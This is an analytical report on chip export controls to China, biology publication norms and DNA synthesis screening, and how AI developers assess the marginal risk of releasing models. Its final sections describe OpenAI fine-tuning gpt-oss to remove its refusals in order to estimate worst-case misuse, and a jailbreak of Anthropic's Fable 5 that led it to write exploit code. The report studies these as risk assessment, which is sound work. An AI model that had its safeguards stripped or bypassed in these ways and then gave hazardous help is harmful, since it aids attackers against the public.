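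So at the start of December 2026 both governments were restricting the trade, and few of Nvidia's best chips could reach China legally.

### How much can Huawei make?

The most detailed public estimate, Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), puts Huawei's output at 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 5.9 million AI chips from Nvidia in 2026. Nvidia's chips are also much faster. Huawei's 2026 output can do as much arithmetic as 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's as much as 23 million, so Huawei makes less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. The gap in actual use may be larger because Nvidia has better software, although Huawei is good at connecting large numbers of weaker chips.

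An H200 has the same processor as an H100 but more memory, so by the same measure, the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong equal about two-thirds of everything Huawei will make in 2026. Beijing is turning down a lot of computing power to protect its own chip industry.

Epoch AI built its estimate from the memory available to Huawei. Half of the 1.5 million chips use a slower, more common type of memory. About 510,000 use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled before the 2024 controls or obtained from smugglers. Only 240,000 use HBM made in China. Many of the processors in Huawei's best 2025 chip also reportedly came from TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer. Huawei had bought about $500 million of TSMC's wafers through a shell company.

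Much of what looked like independent Chinese supply was therefore derived supply. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, and estimates that with only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even this may be optimistic for now. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that in November 2026 no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei would not say where it got the HBM it was shipping.

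The Council on Foreign Relations, which wants to keep the controls, reached a similar result even though it assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate at the time, and 4 million in 2027. Under those assumptions, Huawei's computing power would still fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's to 2 percent, because Nvidia was improving faster. Epoch AI's later figure for 2025 was also 800,000. Supporters of the controls were right about the size of the gap, but most forecasters had underestimated how many chips Huawei could make.

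Estimates of Huawei's output are higher when they are based on processors rather than memory. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, calculated that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. It conservatively estimated that this capacity would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. If these estimates are right, memory is the main obstacle, and Huawei's output could rise quickly once Chinese companies learn to make HBM well.

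Forkast reports that the investment firm Bernstein expects Chinese companies' share of their home market to grow from 17 percent in 2023 to 55 percent by 2027, and their capacity to exceed demand by 2028. That forecast is hard to reconcile with a shortage. But market share can be a misleading measure of self-sufficiency under a ban. If local firms sell 17 chips and foreign firms sell 83, a ban that cuts foreign sales to 10 raises the local share to 63 percent, even though local firms sell no more chips than before. The same caution applies to a claim by Huawei's Eric Xu, reported in ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*, that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China.

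Huawei's sales have grown, however. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that the company expected about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, based on orders from companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that at its annual conference in September 2026, Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip by nine months and admitted that it could not make enough chips to meet demand.

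### Smuggled chips and China's share of computing power

China gets computing power from smuggled chips as well as from Huawei and legal imports. *Diversion and resale* estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of all the AI computing power in China. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The researchers combined two estimates. For the first, they added up the chips reported in indictments and news investigations, the equivalent of nearly 300,000 H100s, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. For the second, they multiplied the number of dealers in China's gray market by the amount each seemed to sell. The first estimate depends heavily on their guess that between 10 and 80 percent of smuggling is detected. Two earlier estimates, by the Center for a New American Security and the newsletter ChinaTalk,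 were somewhat lower but overlapped with the combined estimate.

Trade records give some independent support. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggled chips are derived supply too. But the American controls helped create the smuggling, since smuggled chip sales seem to have surged while the H20 was banned.

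Even with smuggling, China has a small share of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI used customs records and estimates of domestic production and found that about 10 percent of the AI computing power shipped since 2022 had ended up in China, compared with 72 percent in the United States. It separately estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, and that their share was falling. The decline is consistent with the controls working, but American companies' enormous spending on data centers would have reduced China's share anyway.

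### What did the controls add?

China wanted its own chip industry long before the American export controls of October 2022. The government set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan. The next year, in its "Made in China 2025" plan, it set a target of making 70 percent of core components and materials at home by 2025. Huawei launched its first Ascend chip for training AI, made by TSMC, in 2019. In July 2022 the analysis firm TechInsights reported that SMIC was already making simple 7-nanometer chips. So the October 2022 controls can't have led to Huawei's AI chips or SMIC's 7-nanometer process, although both companies had faced earlier American restrictions.

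Investment grew faster afterward. The national fund raised about 204 billion yuan in its second round in 2019 and 344 billion in its third in 2024. SEMI, the trade association, reported that sales of chipmaking equipment in China rose from $28.3 billion in 2022 to $49.6 billion in 2024. But sales had already jumped from $18.7 billion in 2020 to $29.6 billion in 2021. Some of the later purchases were probably stockpiling by companies that expected tighter rules, and much of the equipment was for older chips. Many of the machines also came from abroad, so China still depended on foreign suppliers.

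Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) observes that the controls coincided with faster chip production in China. Showing that the controls caused this would require a comparison, such as with similar Chinese firms that the controls did not affect.

Crosignani and colleagues (2024), in a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, found that when the United States put export controls on a Chinese company, its American suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including ones the controls did not target. Those customers had to look elsewhere, so the controls probably gave other suppliers business from well beyond the listed companies. The study does not establish how much of that business went to Chinese suppliers or whether their products improved.

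Better evidence on innovation comes from a case in which China restricted exports. Around 2010 it limited exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. Alfaro and colleagues (2025) found that innovation then rose outside China in the industries that relied most on these metals. Export restrictions can therefore stimulate innovation abroad. But a manufacturer can often redesign a motor to use less of a metal, while an AI developer who needs more computing power has fewer ways to do without chips.

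The chip controls have most clearly changed who buys from Huawei. Before them, Nvidia had 90 percent of China's market for AI computing, according to Epoch AI, and Chinese technology companies had little reason to put up with Huawei's weaker software. Many still prefer Nvidia. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips with help from Huawei engineers, failed to complete a run, and went back to Nvidia. But each customer who has to use Ascend finds faults that Huawei can fix, which makes the chips more attractive to the next customer. This is the most plausible way the controls create induced supply, and more money for Huawei's research adds to the effect.

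Selling more American chips to China now would not reduce Huawei's output this year, because Huawei already sells everything it can make. The sales might discourage investment in later years, but only if Beijing let the chips in. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia.

Beijing's refusal does not prove, however, that the controls made no difference. Beijing may be refusing partly because Washington has shown that it can cut off supplies at will. If so, the controls changed Chinese policy in a way that lifting them cannot reverse, and China's behavior in 2026 is a poor guide to what it would have done without them. Even if critics are right that the controls were a mistake in 2022, ending them now might not slow Huawei down.

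### Fewer chips now, perhaps more later

Whether the controls have backfired depends on the year and on what you count. The controls could have given China more of its own chips and still left it with less computing power in total.

Epoch AI's forecasts allow a rough comparison between the chips China could buy without export controls and those Huawei could make. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's output in 2028 to be equivalent to nearly 100 million H100s. If China could freely buy a tenth of that, it would get the equivalent of about 10 million. Huawei would make just under 1 million using only Chinese HBM. Even if Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much HBM, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it would make about 11 million.

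Epoch AI calculates that in 2030 Huawei would make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in an optimistic scenario where China greatly expands its memory production. That is more than a tenth of Nvidia's 2028 output. But Nvidia's output will grow too, and if it only doubled between 2028 and 2030, a tenth would be 20 million. China would also have had some Huawei chips without the controls. On these figures the controls still leave China with less computing power in 2030, although the yearly loss is shrinking and Huawei could make up the difference some time after that.

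Huawei's choice of methods shows the long-run danger most clearly. SMIC cannot buy the machines that would let it print much smaller transistors, so Huawei plans to stack layers of processor circuits. It was due to try this first in a 2026 phone chip and does not expect to use it in an Ascend chip until 2030. The controls do not cover many of the tools that join the layers. Besi, a Dutch company that makes some of these tools, got about 27 percent of its sales from China in the first half of 2025 and 45 percent by the fourth quarter. Nvidia is expected to stack processors by 2028, so Huawei might have tried stacking anyway, but the controls gave it a stronger reason to.

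The equipment controls also create a protected market for Chinese toolmakers, just as the chip controls do for Huawei. One of them, Naura, introduced its own machine for bonding chip layers in March 2026. If Chinese firms eventually make good substitutes for all the restricted equipment, the main limit on Huawei's output will disappear, and the customers it gained from the chip controls will matter much more. The most advanced machines for printing circuits are the hardest to replace, and Epoch AI does not expect China to produce them until after 2030.

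## In dual-use biology, does one team's publication make restraint by others pointless?

A rival needs years to copy a machine that prints circuits, but anyone can read a scientific paper on the day it appears. Once one team publishes a finding, other teams achieve very little by withholding the same finding, though withholding the next one may still help. People who want to misuse published biology also need skill and materials, and suppliers can refuse to sell them some of the materials.

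### Four disputes over publication

In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse numbers reported making a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so critics feared that someone could use the finding to make smallpox resist its vaccine. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) recounts that the Australian government favored publication largely because another team might otherwise make such a virus without realizing the danger. A second group at the same institution thought that the result was predictable and that the first group should never have attempted the work.

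One version of "the information is already out there" is that the result was predictable, which weakens the case both for and against publication. If any competent virologist could have foreseen the result, the paper gave little help to attackers and little warning to defenders.

In October 2005 scientists published the last three of the eight gene segments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed at least 50 million people. A second team reported that it had rebuilt the virus. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a new body advising the US government, unanimously supported publication because the work could help the world prepare for another pandemic. The other five segments were already public, so anyone who objected to publishing the last three was objecting to the end of a series that had begun in the 1990s.

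The board was more worried in 2011. Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan had separately altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread between mammals in the laboratory. H5N1 had killed about half the people with confirmed infections, but it did not spread easily from person to person. That December the board advised leaving out the details that would let others repeat the experiments.

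Kawaoka replied in the journal Nature that enough information was already public for someone to make a transmissible virus. Peter Palese, who had worked on the 1918 virus, cited the publication of that work as a precedent. Others pointed out that all the mutations in Fouchier's virus already existed in nature. But they did not all exist in the same strain, and people were worried about the combination.

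In March 2012 the board reversed itself, unanimously for Kawaoka's revised paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. It said the revised papers did not appear to enable immediate misuse, that knowing the mutations could improve surveillance of bird flu, and that international cooperation depended on sharing information. Officials had also failed to find a practical way to give the missing details only to people who needed them. None of these reasons depended on the information already being public. The Dutch government still made Fouchier apply for an export license before sending the paper to the journal Science.

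The fourth dispute concerned horsepox, another relative of smallpox. In January 2018 David Evans of the University of Alberta and his colleagues published a paper on building the virus from synthetic DNA. Critics feared it would help someone recreate smallpox. Evans said the world had to accept that this was possible. Scientists had synthesized poliovirus in 2002, and advisers to the World Health Organization had already warned that the technology to recreate smallpox existed. But a general warning that something is feasible helps much less than a worked example.

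The availability argument also addresses only some of the fears in these cases. Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, observe that the debate had largely moved from deliberate misuse to laboratory safety. A dangerous virus that escapes from a laboratory by accident does the same harm whether or not another team has published the same experiment.

### How one publication changes the case for the next

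Lewis and colleagues suggest that information is highly hazardous only if it adds significantly to the harm someone could do with "what is already widely available". This is a reasonable test, but what is already available includes everything that earlier teams decided to publish. Some of those teams had argued that their own work added little.

The test can also go wrong when several findings are useful only together. Suppose a harmful project depends on three unpublished findings, and a would-be attacker has an independent 10 percent chance of working out each one. The attacker then has a 0.1 percent chance of getting all three. Publishing the first raises that chance to 1 percent, the second to 10 percent, and the third to 100 percent. The third paper does by far the most damage, even though its team can truthfully say that two-thirds of the information was already public.

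Lewis and colleagues make the same point by comparing findings to pieces of a puzzle. They argue that one piece is less hazardous when many others are missing, and that the hardest piece to discover is the most hazardous. So an editor needs to ask whether the finding itself is already public. A large amount of related published work may be a reason for more caution.

A published finding can also become more dangerous over time. The Institute for Progress' *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) puts the cost of the first poliovirus synthesis at $300,000 and the equivalent genetic material today at less than $1,000. An editor who correctly judged in 2002 that few people could afford to misuse a paper could not withdraw it once the price fell.

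### The least cautious team decides

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg coined the term "unilateralist's curse" for a problem that arises when any one of several well-meaning groups can act for all of them. Suppose 20 teams have the same dangerous result, and publishing it would do more harm than good. If each team independently has a 5 percent chance of misjudging this, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one publishes. This can happen even if no team is reckless, because the team that most underestimates the danger determines whether the result is published.

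If one team holds back, there is still a 38 percent chance that the other 19 will too, and even if one of them publishes later, the delay may be useful. A team that wants to publish can use the fact that someone else probably will as an excuse, but if every team does this, publication becomes inevitable.

Bostrom and his co-authors proposed that each team give weight to the others' judgment, for example by voting. If publication in the example required 11 of the 20 teams to agree, a mistaken release would almost never happen. This assumes that the teams' mistakes are independent, but virologists who share the same training and incentives may all misjudge in the same direction. Requiring agreement can also keep useful work from being published, especially if any single reviewer can block a paper, because the most cautious reviewer then decides.

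A team may not even know that others have held back. Lewis and colleagues mention stories of researchers who got a surprising and potentially hazardous result, destroyed their virus stocks and never published it. The next team to get the same result would find nothing in the literature, so it might think it was first and would not learn that others had thought the result too dangerous to share.

Lewis and colleagues therefore recommend considering the hazard before the experiment, when a team has no result to publish. Funders are well placed to do this. In July 2026 the White House issued a policy on high-risk life science research. Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, wrote that it treats some categories of research, including international research without proper oversight, as "too risky to pursue", according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences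 policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). But a US funder has little influence over a foreign laboratory that does not want its money.

### What secrecy costs

Withholding information can hurt defenders more than attackers. In 2013 researchers reported what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin that no existing antitoxin could neutralize. They persuaded a journal to publish their papers without the genetic sequence, which also limited how many laboratories could work on a treatment. Other laboratories eventually received samples and found that an existing antitoxin did work, which they would have learned sooner if the researchers had been more open.

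Some experts think the mousepox paper also helped defenders. It showed that vaccines alone might not be enough against smallpox and encouraged work on drugs.

Secrecy can draw attention too, as it did when Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing. A public argument over whether to suppress a paper can be worse, because people learn from it which paper to look for. Even a public ban can draw attention. Lewis and colleagues cite research suggesting that the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibited biological warfare, convinced Japan that Western powers thought such weapons were useful. Al-Qaeda also began a biological program after hearing Americans worry about bioterrorism. These are good reasons to decide early and privately whether to publish, but they do not show that publishing the details would have been safer.

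The strongest reason to doubt that publication matters much is that laboratory work requires skills papers seldom teach. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, equipment and trained scientists but failed to make an effective biological weapon. If skill is the main obstacle, one more paper may change little.

But then calling the capability "already available" to people without the skill is also misleading. Information that reduces the need for skill could be more dangerous than a startling result. AI developers now test whether their models provide such information.

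The argument that anyone could work out a finding also depends on who might misuse it, and is much stronger for a government weapons program than for a lone amateur. Lewis and colleagues argue that if the only plausible attackers are a few sophisticated ones, it is fairly safe to share a finding that is easy to make, since they probably know it already. If there are many unsophisticated attackers, publicizing even an easy finding can be risky, because many of them would never have thought of it.

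### Can buyers avoid companies that screen DNA?

Many virus genomes are free to read online, but turning one into a virus usually requires synthetic DNA, which companies make to order. An attacker can't download that DNA, so governments and companies can still restrict access to it after the genome is public.

The main restriction is screening, in which a supplier checks what a customer has ordered and who the customer is. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to the synthesis of poliovirus in 2002. Five large companies later formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common standard. They estimated that together they had about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity (Bionity, *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*).

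That made screening a joint restriction, but a voluntary one. Although the group has a large share of capacity, a buyer can still go to a small company outside it. The Institute for Progress counts roughly 200 companies that make gene-length DNA. It reports that several tests of the industry, most of them unpublished, found screening too weak to stop a determined buyer. The best-known test, from 2025, used controversial methods.

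Companies that screen can also lose business to those that do not. Jason Gammack, who runs the American DNA maker Ansa Biotechnologies, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening is costly, delays some orders and sometimes means turning customers away. He wants a law that binds all competitors, which would also help Ansa, but the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) describes the same problem.

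AI may soon reduce part of the cost. The Institute for Progress cites a study in which checking a customer cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with help from AI. On a first order of $70, the human check equals a fifth of the price and the AI-assisted check less than 2 percent.

A single company that doesn't screen would make the whole effort useless only if refused customers could try elsewhere at no risk. Suppose buyers cannot tell which companies screen, screening catches 90 percent of dangerous orders, and half of the buyers it catches are arrested or give up while the rest try again. About 90 percent of malicious buyers eventually succeed if 20 percent of companies screen, but only about 44 percent do if 80 percent screen. Reporting suspicious orders therefore matters as much as refusing them.

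The Institute for Progress reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed model. In it, screening by a few companies achieves almost nothing, but the benefit grows quickly once more than 50 or 60 percent take part. The institute recommends aiming for 80 percent, although that figure is not a threshold in the model. The results depend on how often police catch people and how many others are deterred, and nobody knows either well. Sentinel Bio, whose staff built the model, also funds projects on screening. Still, the pattern shows how a voluntary rise from 10 to 20 percent could make screening look futile even though wider adoption would work.

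### The rules in late 2026

The United States set out a new DNA screening policy on November 5, 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The machines must run only jobs that a verified screening system has authorized. Buyers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

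The new US policy on synthetic DNA replaces a 2024 framework under which suppliers only had to declare that they screened. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will now test the screening systems. 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that the bioengineer Drew Endy called this real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work.

Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still legally buy from suppliers that don't screen. The policy may reach some of them indirectly, because a supplier that must screen for its university customers may find it simplest to screen for everyone. The older framework had this effect even abroad. The Institute for Progress spoke to a German company that began using a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening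 at an inflection point* that access to the American market could spread screening worldwide without a treaty.

Under the policy, the government will publish a list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Researchers need such a list to comply, and it gives companies a reason to join. But it could also weaken the policy. The Institute for Progress had warned that public lists reduce the uncertainty that deters malicious buyers. Requiring every supplier to screen would largely remove this problem.

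California went further in September, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law requiring gene synthesis companies to verify their customers and check what they send out (Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026)). Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening nationally, but neither had passed by mid-November. One, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, would cover every company selling to American customers, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. In June, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had joined DNA manufacturers in an open letter calling for mandatory screening. The Foundation for American Innovation helped to organize the letter (*In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)).

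Other countries are also moving from guidance to law, but slowly. Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024, and New Zealand has introduced legislation. The European Union's Biotech Act, which includes screening, was still a proposal in April 2026 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). By the Institute for Progress's count, the United States, China and the EU have about 70 percent of the companies that make gene-length DNA, and China alone has a third. Western laws could therefore cover much of the market, but reaching 80 percent of companies would be difficult without Chinese cooperation.

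### Sharing data only with vetted researchers

In 2012 the choice over the H5N1 papers was largely between publishing everything and leaving out details that public health laboratories might need. Managed access is a compromise in which a custodian gives sensitive data to people who can show who they are and why they need it. It can preserve much of the benefit of openness, because often only a few people are able to build a defense. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish suggest that telling one key researcher can sometimes bring almost all the benefit of sharing an idea.

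In October 2025 the journal Science tried this with a study by Microsoft researchers and their colleagues. The researchers had found that AI protein-design tools exposed weaknesses in DNA screening software, and had worked with the software's makers to fix them. Science published the main findings, while a nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, took charge of the sensitive data and methods. The nonprofit reviews each request for access and releases the more hazardous material only to applicants who pass stricter checks.

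The Institute for Progress's 2026 guide takes a similar approach. Its writers described their model of screening publicly but share the model itself on request. They also helped with one of the unpublished tests of DNA suppliers. The test's organizers withheld the results to avoid revealing particular weaknesses.

Early in 2026, a group of biosecurity researchers proposed extending managed access to the data used to train biological AI models. Most biological data would stay open, but access would become stricter for the small part that could help a model design more dangerous pathogens. The controls would apply mainly to new data, because nobody can take back what is already in public databases.

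Vetting takes time and can exclude capable scientists at little-known institutions. The Institute for Progress favors a shared credential that researchers could earn once and use with many DNA suppliers and AI companies. Even in a well-run system, a single vetted researcher could leak the data, or another laboratory could produce the same data and publish it. Until that happens, the custodian can change the terms, for example by opening the files once a vaccine is ready.

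## How do AI developers show that a model adds nothing new?

Unlike the custodian of a biology dataset, who can tighten the terms of access later, the developer of an open-weight model cannot recall the copies, so it has to judge before release whether the model would help people do harm. One way to justify a release is to show that people could do as much harm with what is already public. Anthropic used the same reasoning in June 2026 to defend two hosted models that the US government had restricted. Tests can show convincingly that one model is no better than another at a particular task, but it is much harder to show that a whole model adds nothing.

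An early case was GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but published only the smallest of four versions, fearing that people would use the largest for spam and fake news. It released the others in stages. That August, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own model of the same size as the largest version. They had used about $50,000 worth of computing, and they argued that others could do the same. OpenAI released the largest version in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay had given researchers time to look for misuse, but they had no standard way to measure how much the largest version would add to what was already public.

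### Six steps for measuring marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a method for open-weight models. They defined marginal risk as the risk that such models add beyond hosted models or older technology, such as web search. Several of the 25 co-authors worked for organizations that release open models, including Meta and Hugging Face. They adapted the method from computer security, and it has six steps:

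1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defenses that exist without them.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defenses.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects such as phishing emails, disinformation and biological weapons. Six of the studies had gaps, so none of the six could show on its own that open models had increased the risk. The gaps did not make the studies wrong.

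Stanford HAI's *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), a summary for general readers, describes tests of whether language models add to what the internet already provides. In October 2023, MIT researchers reported that open models could provide information useful for creating a pandemic virus, and advised against letting the weights of such models spread. But they had not checked how much of this information was already on the internet. RAND and OpenAI later compared people who used a language model with people who had only the internet, and found that the language model users did not do significantly better.

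"Marginal" here means additional, but some readers took it to mean small, and the researchers had to correct them. The researchers reached opposite conclusions about the two threats they worked through. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for tools that find software flaws automatically, because attackers had long had other tools for this and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people. People had been faking such pictures in Photoshop for years, but an open image model tuned to one person's face let people without any skill make them, sometimes on a phone. Calling this capability "already available" would have overlooked how many more people could now make the pictures.

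A developer can't decide whether to release a model from this method alone, because it leaves out the model's benefits and any risks that nobody has thought of. A finding can also go out of date. Stanford HAI cautions that a marginal risk that is low today could rise as models and defenses change.

### Making gpt-oss as dangerous as possible

OpenAI made a more elaborate comparison in August 2025, before releasing two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. It had trained them to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with a model's weights can train it to stop refusing. Testing only the release versions would therefore have revealed little about how dangerous the models could become.

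In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI trained the larger model as an attacker might. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and at least $1 million worth of computing, who still could not build such a model from scratch. First they rewarded the model for answering dangerous requests until it refused almost none. For biology, they then trained it to search the web and answer questions about laboratory work. In some exercises, it had to find errors that another model had inserted into real protocols. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions. They kept the resulting models private.

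The team compared these models with OpenAI's hosted model o3 and, in biology, with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability. Under its safety policy, a model counts as "High" in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

On OpenAI's four biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the other three. On further tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. On OpenAI's tests, it matched Kimi K2 on practical know-how, did slightly better than DeepSeek at finding errors in protocols, and was not clearly better or worse than any of the three other open-weight models on questions about the stages of creating a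 biological threat. On the fourth test, which used laboratory procedures that experts had written down from their own work and that were not online, even gpt-oss without the extra training clearly beat the other open-weight models.

In cybersecurity, the extra training hardly helped. No version of gpt-oss did better than o3, and neither model could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints.

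Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reaches the same conclusion because some existing open model came close on most of the tests. Saying that the release adds nothing new would therefore overstate OpenAI's finding.

### What the comparison left out

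Because o3 is a hosted model, its scores do not show that people could already get the same help. For the biology tests, OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what someone might get by evading its safeguards. OpenAI can detect some people who do this and close their accounts, but it cannot do that to someone running gpt-oss at home. The comparison with o3 helps to show that gpt-oss is below OpenAI's danger level, but only the comparison with other open-weight models shows what was already available without supervision.

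In one respect, that second comparison was biased toward finding that gpt-oss added something new. The team did not give the rival models the same malicious training, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they had counted only test scores and that ease of use might matter too. According to OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b runs on a single graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory, and gpt-oss-20b needs only 16 gigabytes. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, more than eight times as many as the larger gpt-oss, and needs several such cards. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that the largest open models require so much computing that mainly well-resourced attackers can misuse them. More people can therefore use a smaller model with the same score.

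The team also tested each model alone, although an attacker can use several. Suppose a harmful project has two steps. A model that is already public gets the first right 90 percent of the time and the second 20 percent, while a new model does the reverse. Either model alone completes the project 18 percent of the time, but someone who uses the better model for each step succeeds 81 percent of the time. Comparing the models' average scores, which are identical, would hide this gain. For the same reason, gpt-oss's clear lead in troubleshooting matters more than its average score suggests.

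People may also improve the model after its release. Wallace and colleagues thought it might score higher with better software around it, or with training on the hazardous biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method and pointed out that its imagined attacker did not cover every case. For example, a biology start-up might retrain the model extensively for its own work and publish the result, which others could then misuse. Rival open models will improve too, so gpt-oss may never pull further ahead of them, but a comparison made in August 2025 can't show whether it will.

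### How close counts as equivalent?

Failing to find a significant difference between two models does not show that they are equally capable. If each gets about half of 100 questions right, the margin of error on the gap between them is roughly 14 points either way, so one model could be 10 points better without the test revealing it. (The margin is somewhat smaller if both models tend to fail the same questions.) With fewer questions, a significant difference is even harder to find, which gives developers an incentive to test less. The RAND and OpenAI studies of people with and without a language model have the same limitation, since a small benefit could have gone undetected.

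Drug regulators usually require the manufacturer of a generic medicine to show that the amount reaching the blood is between 80 and 125 percent of the original, with the whole margin of error inside those limits. A small trial that found no difference from the original drug is not enough. An AI developer could likewise decide in advance how large a gap would be harmless, publish that figure, and then use enough test questions to rule out a larger gap.

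OpenAI published no such figure for gpt-oss. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it had adopted nine of them. One of the most urgent of the 17 was to give clear criteria for classing a model as High. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds internally before testing, but it did not reveal them, so outsiders can read the scores but cannot check them against those thresholds. METR did its review under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account.

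Even a well-run equivalence test covers only the tasks in it. In February 2026, the machine learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe, as Zhang (2026) recounts in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. A claim that a model adds nothing has the same weakness, because a single harmful task that only the new model can do would refute it, and nobody can test every task. Showing that another model can do one particular task is much easier, because developers only have to try that task.

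### The order of June 12, 2026

Anthropic made a claim of this narrower kind in June 2026. On June 9 it had released two versions of the same underlying model, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable had safeguards against dangerous requests and went on general sale. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic, then found a way to prompt Fable that bypassed its safeguards. Fable identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

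The government's account came largely from David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers. He said that a trusted partner had reported the bypass and that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused and the government acted "reluctantly". *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) cites a Semafor report that officials also suspected a China-linked group of gaining access to Mythos, which might have let it copy the model by distillation. Anthropic said the White House had not mentioned this when they discussed the bypass. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness".

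Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic late on Friday, June 12. Its ban on foreign nationals included those employed by Anthropic, and it threatened criminal charges, according to the headline of PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026). The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

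In the statement that evening that named GPT-5.5 as an alternative, Anthropic also said the flaws were minor and already known, and that public models could find them without any bypass. It warned that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt" new releases, but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair process set out in law.

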